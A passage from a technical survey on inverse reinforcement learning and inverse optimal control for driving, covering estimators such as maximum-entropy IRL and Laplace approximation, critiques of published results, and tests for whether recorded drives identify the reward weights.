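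The reward is $R(s) = \sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i(s)$. Label the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. The advantage of action 1 over action $a$ is then proportional to $\alpha^\top F^{(a)}\phi(s)$, with

$$F^{(a)} = \sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t \big(Z^{(1)}\big)^t\big(Z^{(1)}-Z^{(a)}\big).$$

The expert's policy is strictly optimal when this expression is positive for every $s$ and every other action. A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the algorithm requires the expression to be at least 1 at closely spaced points and relies on smoothness to keep it positive between them. Among the coefficients that satisfy these constraints, a linear program picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values. The points are still a kind of grid, but the car doesn't jump between them, so they add no randomness to its motion.

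Dexter and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the dynamics, the recovered reward makes the expert's policy optimal with high probability. The number of samples needed grows like $k^2\log k$. One condition is that the largest row sum of absolute values in $Z^{(a)}$ must be below $1/(2\gamma)$. For any orthonormal basis that includes the constant function, that function's row of $Z^{(a)}$ contains an entry of exactly 1, because a probability density integrates to 1. The guarantee therefore needs $\gamma < 1/2$. For a driver with $\beta = 0.1$, this would mean steps of at least seven seconds. In one of their experiments, Dexter and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.7$ and a row-sum bound of 1.45, which is outside the proven range, and the failure rate still fell with more samples as the theory predicts. The method may therefore work far outside the range the proof covers.

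Short steps cause difficulty here too, because the less the next state varies, the narrower its density and the more basis functions it takes to describe. Suppose a four-metre lane is rescaled to run from $-1$ to 1, and gusts spread the car's position by 2 centimetres per step. The expansion then needs about $k = 190$ basis functions before the coefficients fall to 1% of the largest. For that $k$, the sample bound for estimating $Z^{(a)}$ to within 0.2 with 95% confidence is about 400 million transitions per action, although the paper's simulations needed fewer. The expansion can't be used at all if the car's motion has no randomness, because the next state then has no density.

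The work required generally grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dexter and colleagues avoid this when the state splits into parts that move independently, since the observer can then solve each part separately and add up the rewards. Sideways and forward motion on a straight road might split this way, but position and speed can't, because the speed determines the next position. The method also doesn't resolve the ambiguity described in the earlier sections. It returns one of the rewards that fit, selected by the preference for small coefficients.

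### Refitting at smaller steps

To check whether the time step has affected the weights, the observer can fit the same recording at $h$, $h/2$ and $h/4$, using every fourth sample, every second sample and every sample. The observer has to rescale the discount factor, the rewards and the temperature for each fit, and should compare only quantities that the driving determines, such as $q/r$ in the lane model. The table shows the estimates for the scalar driver, whose true ratio is 1 without discounting.

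| How the observer fits | $h=0.1$ | $h=0.05$ | $h=0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded control used as the discrete gain | 1.111 | 1.053 | 1.026 |
| Control from successive positions | 1.0008 | 1.0002 | 1.0001 |
| The same, with 1 cm of position noise | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.95 |
| The same without noise, discount factor left at 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.41 |

In the first row, each halving of the step roughly halves the error. The observer can then extrapolate by doubling the finer estimate and subtracting the coarser one: $2\times1.026 - 1.053 = 0.999$. This is Richardson extrapolation, which Yu and Ni use to cancel sampling bias in their method. In the last two rows, the estimates move further apart as the step shrinks, so extrapolating would make them worse. Growing differences point to noise or to a quantity that the observer forgot to rescale. If the cause is noise, the observer can use a longer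 step or apply the same filter to all signals.

If the fit uses a grid of states, the grid spacing needs to be tested separately from the time step. If only the time step were refined and the grid were kept at 10 centimetres, the estimate from matching the total squared offset would stay at 1.21 and appear to have converged. Halving the grid spacing gives 1.10, and halving it again gives 1.05.

A related check is to keep the weights fixed and change the time step of the forward problem. In *Time Dependent Inverse Optimal Control using Trigonometric Basis Functions*, Rickenbach, Arcari and Zeilinger (2023) tested the costs they had recovered for simulated springs and pendulums this way, varying both the sampling time and the horizon. If weights fitted at one step predict the driving badly at another, they probably depend partly on the discretisation.

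## Estimating the reward from recorded driving

A real recording contains a limited number of imperfect drives, and an estimator is a procedure for turning them into weights. When many sets of weights fit the drives equally well, the estimator still returns only one, which usually depends on a detail of the procedure, such as the starting point of a search or a penalty on large weights. In most of the methods below, the total reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is $\theta^\top f(\xi)$, where $f(\xi)$ lists the features summed along the trajectory and $\theta$ lists their weights.

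### Solving the optimality conditions

Residual methods put the recorded drive into the equations that an optimal drive must satisfy and choose the weights that leave the smallest error, or residual. For the car with acceleration control and no discounting, the calculus of variations gives

$$q_1x - q_2\ddot x + r\,x^{(4)} = 0,$$

where $x^{(4)}$ is the fourth time derivative. The weight $q_{12}$ on position error times speed error has dropped out. The driver with gain $(1,2)$ who starts one metre from the target with no speed error follows $x = (1+t)e^{-t}$. Substituting this path and dividing by $e^{-t}$ leaves

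$$(q_1 - q_2 + r)\,t + (q_1 + q_2 - 3r) = 0 .$$

This holds at all times only if $q_1 = r$ and $q_2 = 2r$, which are the true weights. The observer has to fix the scale first, for example by setting $r=1$, because weights of zero leave no residual at all. If the fit includes $q_{12}$, the residual is the same for every value of it, and a least-squares routine that prefers small solutions returns zero. A reader could easily mistake that zero for a finding about the driver. (Some drives determine even less. A driver who starts with $v=-x$ follows $e^{-t}$, which gives only the equation $q_1 - q_2 + r = 0$. The next section has tests for this.)

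Noise is a serious problem for this version. Estimating $x^{(4)}$ from five positions multiplies their errors by 1, $-4$, 6, $-4$ and 1, so the noise is $\sqrt{70}\,\sigma/h^4$. With errors of 1 centimetre at ten samples a second, that is about 840 m/s⁴, while the true value in the example never exceeds 3. Pontryagin's maximum principle states the same conditions with first derivatives only, but adds unknowns called costates, which measure how the remaining cost changes with the state. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, point out that the conditions are necessary for optimality but not sufficient. The recorded drive may therefore be only locally optimal for the recovered cost, and a controller that optimises this cost may drive differently.

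For linear systems, the observer can estimate the gain by least squares and then look for a cost that explains it. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, do this when the dynamics are also unknown. They prove that their algorithm converges to some member of the set of dynamics and costs that reproduce the behaviour, but they do not aim to find the true one. That set can be very wide. Suppose the lane driver's recorded gain is 0.5 and the offset shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per second. In $\dot x = ax+bu$, this fixes only $a - 0.5b = -0.5$. The scalar formula $q/\rho = K(K-2a/b)$ then gives a $q/\rho$ of 0.25 if $b=1$ and $a=0$, 0.75 if $b=0.5$ and $a=-0.25$, and 0.06 if $b=1.6$ and $a=0.3$.

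### A consistent estimator for nonlinear systems

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the right answer as the data grow. Wang and colleagues construct one for nonlinear systems with random disturbances. They write the cost as $\theta^\top f(x,u)$, let $V(x)$ stand for the least cost still to come, and define

$$\psi(x,u) = \theta^\top f(x,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')] - V(x).$$

The function $\psi$ is the extra cost of taking action $u$ now and behaving optimally afterwards. The estimator chooses $\theta$ and $V$ together to minimise the average of $\psi$ over the recorded state-action pairs, while keeping $\psi$ nonnegative for every state and action. With a perfect expert and unlimited data, that average is zero. A constant cost would make $\psi$ zero everywhere and fit any behaviour, so the estimator also requires the integral of $\psi$ over all states and actions to be at least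 1.

Wang and colleagues make this computable by representing $V$ and $\psi$ as polynomials and building $\psi$ from sums of squares, which keeps it nonnegative. The resulting problem is convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global minimum.

Apart from the change of sign, the costs for which $\psi$ is nonnegative everywhere and zero for the expert's actions form the set that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derived for a noiseless expert. The estimator searches the part of this set that the chosen features can express. If several costs remain, it returns whichever one the solver reaches.

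The consistency theorem therefore shows that the recorded actions become optimal for the estimated cost as the polynomial degrees and the number of drives grow. The weights converge to the true ones only if the solution is unique up to scale. Wang and colleagues leave the conditions for uniqueness to future research, but note that $u^2$ and $u^4$, for example, both make it optimal to do nothing. They can still recover the policy by training a neural network to copy the recorded actions, with $\psi$ as an extra penalty. They prove that the network's average squared error over the states the expert visits goes to zero.

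The true costs were known in these simulations. One test used 400 randomly chosen quadratic costs for what is effectively the car with acceleration control, sampled exactly every 0.1 seconds, and the errors in the weights clustered near zero. The features contained only squared terms, so the test excluded the cross term that driving can't reveal. For an inverted pendulum, about 100 one-step recordings reduced the error in the weights to 5% or 2%, depending on the degree of the polynomials, and more data did not reduce it further. The theory assumes known dynamics and an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, which human drivers don't do.

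### Matching feature averages

Maximum-entropy IRL allows for inconsistent drivers. With deterministic dynamics, no discounting and a temperature of 1, the entropy-regularised driver follows each trajectory with probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\xi)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\theta^\top f(\xi')},$$

where the sum runs over every trajectory the driver could have taken. The estimator picks the weights that make the recorded trajectory $\xi_D$ most probable. Its log-probability is $\theta^\top f(\xi_D) - \log Z(\theta)$, and the derivative of the second part with respect to the weight $\theta_k$ is

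$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial\theta_k} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\xi'} f_k(\xi')\,e^{\theta^\top f(\xi')} = \sum_{\xi'} P(\xi')\,f_k(\xi').$$

This is the average of feature $k$ under the model, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\xi_D) = f(\xi_D) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f].$$

If the recorded driver brakes less than the model predicts, the weight on braking falls, which makes braking rarer in the model. The search stops when the recorded and predicted averages agree. With several recordings, the observer adds up their gradients.

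Differentiating again gives minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model. Every local maximum of the log-likelihood is therefore global, but the log-likelihood can be flat in some directions. If some combination of features, $c^\top f$, has the same value for every trajectory available in a scene, its recorded and expected values always agree, and the gradient has no component along $c$. Gradient ascent then never changes the weights in that direction. The cross term in a clip with a fixed start and end is one such combination, so a search that starts from random weights returns a random $q_{12}$. Adding a penalty on the squared weights makes the search return zero.

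The formula also gives the highest-entropy distribution among all distributions over trajectories with the recorded feature averages, which is how the method got its name. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) and *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) both credit the method with addressing the ambiguity of the reward. But the entropy principle selects one distribution over trajectories, and where the likelihood is flat, many different rewards produce that distribution.

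The difficult part is computing $Z$, because it sums over all the paths a car can take, and there are infinitely many. A grid fine enough to approximate them is practical only for a few state variables. The remaining methods differ mainly in how they approximate $Z$.

### Expanding around the demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replaced the sum over all trajectories with an integral that has a closed form. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the whole recorded sequence of actions, with $d$ numbers in it, and $R(\mathbf{u})$ its total reward. Let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of $R$ at $\mathbf{u}$, i.e. its first and second derivatives with respect to the actions. For another sequence $\tilde{\mathbf{u}}$,

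$$R(\tilde{\mathbf{u}}) \approx R(\mathbf{u}) + (\tilde{\mathbf{u}}-\mathbf{u})^\top g + \tfrac12(\tilde{\mathbf{u}}-\mathbf{u})^\top H(\tilde{\mathbf{u}}-\mathbf{u}).$$

Integrating the exponential of the right-hand side over $\tilde{\mathbf{u}}$ is a standard Gaussian integral. The factor $e^{R(\mathbf{u})}$ cancels, and

$$\log P(\mathbf{u}) \approx \tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12\log|{-H}| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

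This is a Laplace approximation. At a peak of the reward, $H$ is negative definite, so the first term is zero or negative. It penalises weights under which small changes to the recorded actions would have increased the reward. The second term favours weights that make the peak sharp.

A single decision shows what each term contributes. A driver one metre from the lane centre makes one correction $u$, with reward $-q(1+u)^2 - \rho u^2$. The best correction is $u^* = -q/(q+\rho)$. Working out $g$ and $H$ gives, apart from a constant,

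$$\log P(u) = -(q+\rho)(u-u^*)^2 + \tfrac12\log(q+\rho),$$

which is exact here because the reward is quadratic. If the recorded corrections average $-0.2$ metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, the likelihood is highest at $u^* = -0.2$ and $q+\rho = 1/(2\times0.1^2) = 50$, so $q=10$ and $\rho=40$. The average correction determines the ratio of the weights, and the scatter determines their size. With only one recording there is no scatter. The first term can then be exactly zero while the second grows without limit, so the estimated weights become infinite.

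Because the method compares the driver's trajectory only with nearby alternatives, the driver doesn't need to have found the best route overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who executes every turn perfectly on a poor route. However, the method also gets no information from the routes the driver rejected. It assumes deterministic dynamics and a fixed horizon. Because of the fixed horizon, it would treat the end of an ordinary motorway recording as the end of the driver's horizon and return a definite value of $q_{12}$ that depends on where the recording stops.

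The logarithm is undefined if the recorded drive lies in a valley of the reward. To avoid this, Levine and Koltun first add an artificial feature to the reward that makes every recorded drive a peak, then gradually remove it. Solving for $H^{-1}g$ directly takes time proportional to the cube of the drive's length, but approximating the dynamics as linear around the recorded drive makes the time proportional to the length.

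They knew the true reward in two of their tests, a simulated robot arm and navigation on a plane. They computed optimal paths for the learned reward from 32 new starting points and measured how much less true reward those paths earned than the best possible paths. On the plane, the method converged to the correct policy even from examples that were only locally optimal, whereas maximum-entropy IRL on a grid did not. This test scores the behaviour a reward produces, so two different rewards with the same optimal paths would get the same score.

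The driving test had no true reward. People drove a simulated car with continuous steering, accelerator and brake in three styles, and the method learned from sixteen 13-second examples. The features were speed, deviation from lane centres, and smooth bumps around the front, back and sides of other cars. Levine and Koltun compared the learned driving with human drives they had held back from the fit:

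| Style | Average speed in km/h, learned (human) | Seconds close behind another car | Seconds close in front of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 (158.2) | 3.5 (3.5) | 12.5 (16.7) |
| Evasive | 150.1 (149.5) | 7.2 (4.5) | 3.7 (2.8) |
| Tailgating | 97.5 (115.3) | 111.0 (99.5) | 0.0 (7.0) |

The paper describes the statistics as similar. They match well for the aggressive style, but the learned tailgater drives 18 km/h slower than the human one.

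### Summing over candidate trajectories

Another approximation replaces $Z$ with a sum over a limited set of candidate trajectories. The gradient keeps its form, except that the expected features are averaged over the candidates. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups used this method on recorded traffic. None knew the drivers' true rewards, so they could only measure how closely the fitted rewards reproduced the recorded driving.

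*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses recordings of American roundabouts from the INTERACTION dataset, sampled every 0.1 seconds. The data included 113 drives without interaction (80 for fitting, 33 for testing) and 233 pairs of cars in which one was merging (150 for fitting, 83 for testing). The features were the squared difference from the speed limit, squared acceleration along and across the road, and squared jerk. For merging, they also included two measures of how close the cars would come within the next second. To sample trajectories, the method first finds collision-free paths, then smooths them and assigns speed profiles, including one set for yielding and one for going first.

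The three comparison methods were the Laplace approximation, a method that approximates $Z$ using only the best trajectory, and a neural network that learns its own features. The table gives the mean distance in metres between predicted and recorded trajectories, on the roads used for fitting and on new ones.

| Method | No interaction, same roads | No interaction, new roads | Merging, same roads | Merging, new roads |
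|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neural network | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

In the first case, the neural network learned from only 80 drives, which Wu and colleagues suggest was too few. On the same roads without interaction, their method's advantage over the Laplace approximation is 2 centimetres. They also report higher likelihoods for their method, but they computed every method's likelihoods over candidates from their own sampler, which favours the method fitted to those candidates. Their method's clearest advantage is speed. Fitting it took 5 or 6 minutes, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for the Laplace approximation and 21 to 30 hours for the method that recomputes the best trajectory.

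Setting all the weights to zero also maximizes that last method's objective. The best trajectory always earns at least as much reward as the recorded one, so the approximate log-likelihood is never above zero, and it equals zero when all the weights are zero. Getting a more useful answer depends on constraining the weights or on when the search stops.

Huang and colleagues fitted a separate reward to each of 100 drivers on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They used the NGSIM recordings, which Thiemann and colleagues had found to be very noisy, and smoothed the positions first. The features were speed, acceleration in both directions, jerk, closeness to the cars in front and behind, collisions, and the braking that the driver's manoeuvre would force on others. Each scene had about 30 candidate trajectories, each combining a target speed within 5 m/s of the current one with a choice of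 lane. The distance between the predicted and actual positions after five seconds, averaged over test scenes, was 2.07 metres with individual rewards, 2.68 with one shared reward, 4.50 with standard rule-based models of car following and lane changing, and 4.99 if the car was assumed to keep its velocity.

Two details make these differences less impressive. The reward models were scored on the best of their three most probable trajectories, while the rule-based models produced only one. Also, Huang and colleagues divided 50 to 70 seconds of footage of each driver into 50 five-second scenes, which must overlap heavily. They randomly chose 35 scenes for fitting and 15 for testing, so most test scenes share several seconds with scenes used in the fit. This overlap helps rewards fitted to individual drivers more than it helps a reward shared by all drivers.

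At Volkswagen, Rosbach and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL to tune the planner of a prototype car in places without other traffic. In each planning cycle, the planner generates about 4,000 candidates and scores them on 12 features. Seven features describe the car's motion, and the rest describe things like its distance to the kerb and lane centre. When the weights started at random, learning reduced the distance between the planner's choice and the human drive by 73% on straight roads and 43% on bends. When they started from values tuned by an expert, the reductions were 22% and 4%. Rosbach and colleagues learned separate weights for straights and bends, which is convenient for tuning, but one set should work for both if the weights describe a lasting preference.

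They also report that the difference in value between the planner's and the demonstrated trajectories fell by about two thirds. The distances are better evidence, because value is computed from the weights being learned, so the difference in value would also fall if all the weights shrank.

*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) later fitted reward weights to 10,564 recordings of city driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 10 to 30 candidate plans for each. A neural network predicted how other road users would react to each candidate. The method chose plans closer to the recorded driving than the baselines did. The demonstrations came from Waymo's own self-driving cars, so even a perfectly recovered reward would describe a self-driving system rather than a human driver.

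### How the candidates affect the weights

The fit compares the recorded drive only with the candidates, so changing the candidates can change the weights. Suppose a driver can keep their distance from the car ahead or close up on it, and keeps their distance 90% of the time. With one candidate of each kind, the fitted weight on closing up is $-\log 9 \approx -2.2$. If the sampler produces ten nearly identical candidates that close up, the weight becomes $-\log 90 \approx -4.5$. The driver then appears to dislike closing up twice as much, though the driving is the same.

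Wu and colleagues deal with this by dividing the feature space into bins and resampling until each bin holds about the same number of candidates. After resampling, the likelihood of the test drives rose both for driving without interaction and for merging. The mean distance fell from 0.26 to 0.21 metres without interaction but rose from 0.067 to 0.072 metres for merging. Binning spreads the candidates evenly over the chosen features, so the weights depend on that choice. The alternative is to divide each candidate's contribution by its probability under the sampler, which estimates the original integral.

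The estimate also depends on the range of the candidates. In the first section, the lane driver's sideways speed had a standard deviation of 0.11 metres per second around the best action. A uniformly random choice within 0.19 metres per second of it has the same standard deviation. An observer whose candidates cover only that range would therefore match the recorded average with a weight of zero and conclude that the driver has no preference. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of arm movements, warns that sampled trajectories often lie too close to the observed ones to explore the alternatives.

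Collisions cause the opposite problem. The recorded drives contain none, while some candidates do, so the gradient for the collision weight is negative whatever the other weights are. Without a penalty on large weights, the collision weight would go to minus infinity. Huang and colleagues fixed it at $-10$ because this predicted the driving better than a learned weight did. The value therefore doesn't measure how much risk a driver accepts to save a minute.

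Whether a candidate ends in a collision also depends on what the other cars do. When Huang and colleagues made the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths whatever the candidate did, the shared reward's error fell slightly on the training scenes, from 2.23 to 2.16 metres, but rose on the test scenes, from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. They attribute this to some reasonable manoeuvres now appearing to end in collisions, which biased the estimate of $Z$. They add that the reward is used only to score candidates, and that whether it would work in ordinary reinforcement learning needs further investigation.

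In the Volkswagen planner, the candidate trajectories depend on the reward weights because the planner discards low-value options as it searches. The human drive also has to be one of the candidates, so Rosbach and colleagues replaced it with the closest trajectory the planner had found. These replacements were 7% closer to the real drives when the planner started from the expert's weights than when it started from random ones, so the initial weights affect which trajectory is used in place of the human drive.

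### How the units affect the weights

Features have different units, so observers usually rescale them before fitting. Wu and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the dataset. If that value is $F$, a weight of $\theta$ on the rescaled feature is equivalent to a weight of $\theta/F$ on the original. A tracking error in one car that doubled the largest value of the jerk feature would therefore double the reported weight on jerk, even if the drivers' trade-offs were the same.

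Relative to acceleration along the road, their fitted weights for jerk and sideways acceleration were 0.363 and 0.001 without interaction, and 0.007 and 0.002 when merging. They conclude that people care most about acceleration along the road and pay less attention to jerk when interacting. But the 50-fold drop in the jerk weight could also come partly from different maxima or different candidates in the two datasets. A simpler explanation for the small sideways weight is that, on a roundabout, the curve of the road largely determines sideways acceleration at a given speed, so it adds little to what the speed term already captures.

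Fixed units avoid part of this problem. Huang and colleagues (2022) divide acceleration by 5 m/s² and jerk by 10 m/s³ in every dataset, so the weights keep the same meaning across datasets. The choice of units still affects the result if the fit penalises large weights, as nearly all these fits do. Doubling a feature's divisor doubles the weight needed for the same behaviour and quadruples the squared penalty, so the fit shrinks that feature's influence more.

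### Matching short segments

In *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gao and Hsu plan over short segments instead of the whole drive. At each step, their algorithm samples many control sequences of length $K$ from the current state and gives more weight to those with low cost, correcting for how probable each sequence was under the sampler. The update uses the maximum-entropy gradient for a short segment, which is the difference between the gradient of the cost along the expert's next $K$ steps and the weighted average of that gradient over the samples. The simulated car then moves one step and the procedure repeats. A neural network gives the cost of each state, and the control cost is quadratic and fixed in advance, which sets the scale of the learned cost.

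If the error on every segment is below $\epsilon$, the distributions of states visited by the learned controller and the expert provably differ by less than $T\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ over $T$ steps. This bound grows linearly with $T$, whereas errors from simply copying the expert's actions can grow with $T^2$. But the measure of difference can't exceed 1, so for a task of 1,000 steps the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below two millionths.

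A short window also changes which cost fits. Take the flat lane in continuous time and an observer who matches the first action of each plan. A driver who plans $S$ seconds ahead and ignores everything later uses the gain

$$K = \sqrt{q/\rho}\;\tanh\!\big(S\sqrt{q/\rho}\big).$$

The recorded driver has a gain of 0.5 and plans far ahead, so the true ratio $q/\rho$ is 0.25. An observer who assumes a five-second planning window infers 0.26. The inferred ratio rises to 0.36 with a two-second window, 0.60 with one second and 1.09 with half a second. When the assumed window is short, most of the benefit of returning to the centre lies beyond it, so the fit matches the driver's behaviour by increasing the penalty for being off centre now. The recovered penalty then includes some of the value of future states, and it will predict badly for a planner with a different window.

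Xu and colleagues varied the window on a simulated hopping robot, where they knew the true reward. With $K=5$ the score levelled off at about 1,100. It reached 3,072 with $K=20$ and 3,083 with $K=100$, but the longest window needed ten times as much simulated experience. On a racing game where the state is a 96-by-96-pixel image, their method earned 40% of the expert's score, while the best of the three alternatives earned 9%. The car kept to its lane and took sharp turns, but drove too slowly. These scores measure how good the driving was under the true reward. Xu and colleagues didn't compare the learned cost itself with the true one.

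### Driving results from 2025 and 2026

Recent driving studies still use the maximum-entropy likelihood, often as one part of a larger system. *SocialTraj* (2025) reduces each driver's reward to a single angle, the social value orientation, which describes how the driver weighs their own interests against other people's. Estimating only one parameter leaves much less ambiguity, but the assumed reward formula determines everything else about the driver's preferences.

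*Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) models drivers at junctions without traffic lights. All the shared weights ended close to their starting value of 1. The paper attributes this to the rescaling of the cost terms, which it says already gave a nearly optimal trade-off. The weights would also stay near 1 if the predictions hardly depended on them, as in the flat directions described above. Refitting from very different starting weights would help to separate the two explanations.

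*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) is the most informative recent example for this question. It concerns small vehicles that travel in pairs. Each demonstration is one recorded instant. The planner generates its usual candidates, and the one closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds counts as the driver's choice. The fit uses the partner's recorded path instead of a predicted one, so that prediction errors don't affect the weights. The average log-likelihood of the driver's choice was $-4.774$ if candidates were picked at random, $-3.786$ with equal weights on all features and $-3.346$ with the fitted weights, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.8%, 2.3% and 3.5%. About 70% of the gain in log-likelihood came from having sensible features, before any weights were learned.

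The vehicles then ran with several weights that differed from the fitted ones. A fit that ranks candidates at a single instant can't detect problems that build up over a run, such as the pair repeatedly swapping sides or spinning on the spot, so the weights that best explained the drivers' choices were not the ones that made the planner work. Recovered rewards may also fail to transfer to different road layouts or traffic densities, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review of traffic modelling, still lists as a limitation.

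## Testing whether the data determine the weights

The twenty drives an observer has may not determine a weight, even if more varied driving would. The estimators in the last section return a value for the weight whether or not the data determine it. Several tests can detect an undetermined weight, and the first ones don't require fitting anything.

### Counting the unknowns

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, by Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, counts the unknowns for the replanning controller described earlier. An observer records $K$ states and the first action of the plan made in each. With $m$ controls this gives $Km$ numbers, so $p$ unknown cost parameters require

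$$p \le Km .$$

Recording for longer doesn't always help, because every action comes from the same policy $u = Mx + b$. With $n$ state components, $M$ contains $mn$ numbers and $b$ contains $m$, so the observer also needs

$$p \le m(n+1) .$$

If the cost has no linear terms, $b$ is zero and the limit falls to $mn$, which is two for the car with acceleration control. The weights on squared position error, squared speed error and the product of the two errors, measured relative to the weight on effort, are three unknowns, so the car fails the test however long the recording is.

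Passing the count is necessary but not sufficient to identify the cost. Jin and colleagues give an exact condition that accounts for the observer seeing only part of each plan. A candidate cost fits an observation if some choice of the unseen actions makes the whole plan optimal under that cost. The data identify the cost when exactly one candidate fits every observation.

A two-step plan in the lane model is small enough to check. Let the next offset be $x+u$, and let the driver pay $qx^2$ for each of the next two offsets and $u^2$ for each of the two actions. The observer sees a car one metre off centre and a first action of $-0.6$, so the next offset is 0.4. The second action $w$ is unknown. The plan is optimal if

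$$w + q(0.4+w) = 0, \qquad -0.6 + 0.4q + q(0.4+w) = 0 .$$

Eliminating $w$ gives $2q^2+q-3=0$, so $q$ is 1 or $-1.5$. The penalty $q$ can't be negative, so this single observation identifies it as 1. In larger problems the conditions are also polynomial equations, and Jin and colleagues solve them numerically and list all the solutions when there are finitely many.

### Samples that add nothing

The affine hull of the recorded states is the smallest point, line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that contains them all. Because the policy is $Mx+b$, the actions at the recorded states determine the action everywhere in the hull. Jin and colleagues draw two conclusions from this. A new sample inside the hull cannot rule out any cost that fitted before, and all the costs that fit predict the same action throughout the hull. (If the cost has no linear terms, the same holds for the linear span,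 which adds the origin to the hull.)

The driver with gain $(1,2)$ who starts with $v=-x$ stays on that line, so ten thousand samples from the drive contain no more information than two. The gain $(2,3)$ fits them as well as the true gain does, although it is optimal for $4x^2+5v^2+u^2$ and the true gain is optimal for $x^2+2v^2+u^2$. Off the line, the two gains predict accelerations that differ by at most the norm of the difference in gains times the distance from the line. For a car at rest one metre ahead of its target, this bound is $\sqrt2\times1/\sqrt2=1$. The true gain predicts an acceleration of $-1$ there and the other predicts $-2$, so the difference equals the bound.

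If only the linear terms are unknown, we can learn as much about them from one exact observation as from any amount of driving. All the costs that fit that observation predict the right action in every state, even though they may imply different targets.

Jin and colleagues also tested how an inferred cost transfers to a different planning horizon. They simulated the car with exact sampling, a known effort weight and eight observed actions from a controller that planned ten steps ahead. The recovered state weights differed from the true ones by 0.24 in matrix norm. They don't explain this error, but their counting condition predicts it, because the fit has three unknowns and the gain supplies only two numbers. When the horizon changed to four steps, the recovered cost predicted actions with a mean error of 0.16, compared with 0.70 for a policy copied from the recording. At two steps, the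 errors were 0.38 and 1.86. The recovered cost therefore predicted actions much better than the copied policy, even though the data only partly determined it, but its errors also grew as the horizon moved further from the recorded one.

### The rank of the equations

For drives with a known end, Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem to linear equations. They set the control cost to $R=I$ and the final cost to zero. With $N$ time points, Pontryagin's principle gives

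$$-u_t = \sum_{s=t+1}^{N-1} B^\top (A^\top)^{s-t-1}\, Q\, x_s .$$

The observer knows everything here except $Q$, so each recorded control gives one linear equation in the entries of $Q$. The coefficients of all the equations form a matrix with one column for each of the $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries. If the columns are linearly independent, only one $Q$ fits.

Take the car with Euler steps of one second, so that $x'=x+v$ and $v'=v+u$, and five time points. The true cost is $x^2+v^2+u^2$. A driver who starts 5 metres short of the target at 5 metres per second optimally applies $-4, -1, 0, 0$ and stops 1 metre past it. The equations, starting from the third control and working back, are

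$$q_{12}=0, \qquad q_1+2q_{12}=1, \qquad 3q_1+2q_{12}+q_2=4 .$$

They give $q_1=1$, $q_{12}=0$ and $q_2=1$. The known ending reveals even the cross term.

A second driver with the same cost starts 13 metres past the target and approaches it at 6 metres per second. The optimal controls are $2, 2, 1, 0$, and the equations are

$$q_{12}-q_2=-1, \qquad q_1+3q_{12}-3q_2=-2, \qquad 5q_1+7q_{12}-7q_2=-2 .$$

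Only the difference between $q_2$ and $q_{12}$ appears in these equations, which fix $q_1=1$ and $q_2=1+q_{12}$. Any $q_{12}$ between $-0.62$ and $1.62$ then gives a cost that is never negative. The equations can't separate $q_2$ from $q_{12}$ because raising both by $c$ adds $c(2xv+v^2)$ per step, which sums to $c$ times the squared final position plus a constant. This driver happens to end exactly on the target, where the derivative of the squared position is zero, so the extra term doesn't affect the conditions for an optimum.

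Both drivers have the same cost, dynamics and horizon, but only the first drive identifies the weights.

Zhang and colleagues also give an easier test. If $N\ge n+2$ and the data include $n$ drives whose second-last states are linearly independent, the matrix has full rank. Together, the two drives above pass this test because their second-last states, $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$, are linearly independent. The test can reject sufficient data, such as the first drive alone.

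When the true $Q$ puts a positive cost on every nonzero state, full column rank is also necessary. Otherwise, the requirement that costs be nonnegative can be enough to determine $Q$ without full column rank. In a three-state example from the same paper, the data do not constrain one direction of $Q$, but the true cost penalises only one combination of the states, and any change to $Q$ in that direction makes some state's cost negative. I would not rely on this with measured data, because the true cost lies on the edge of the allowed set and a small error can push the estimate off it.

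*Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* gives a similar condition on the data when there are random disturbances and measurement errors. Its estimator converges to the true cost if, among other conditions, the starting states can lie in every direction from the origin and the longest planning horizon is at least $n+1$.

### Nonlinear systems and controls at their limits

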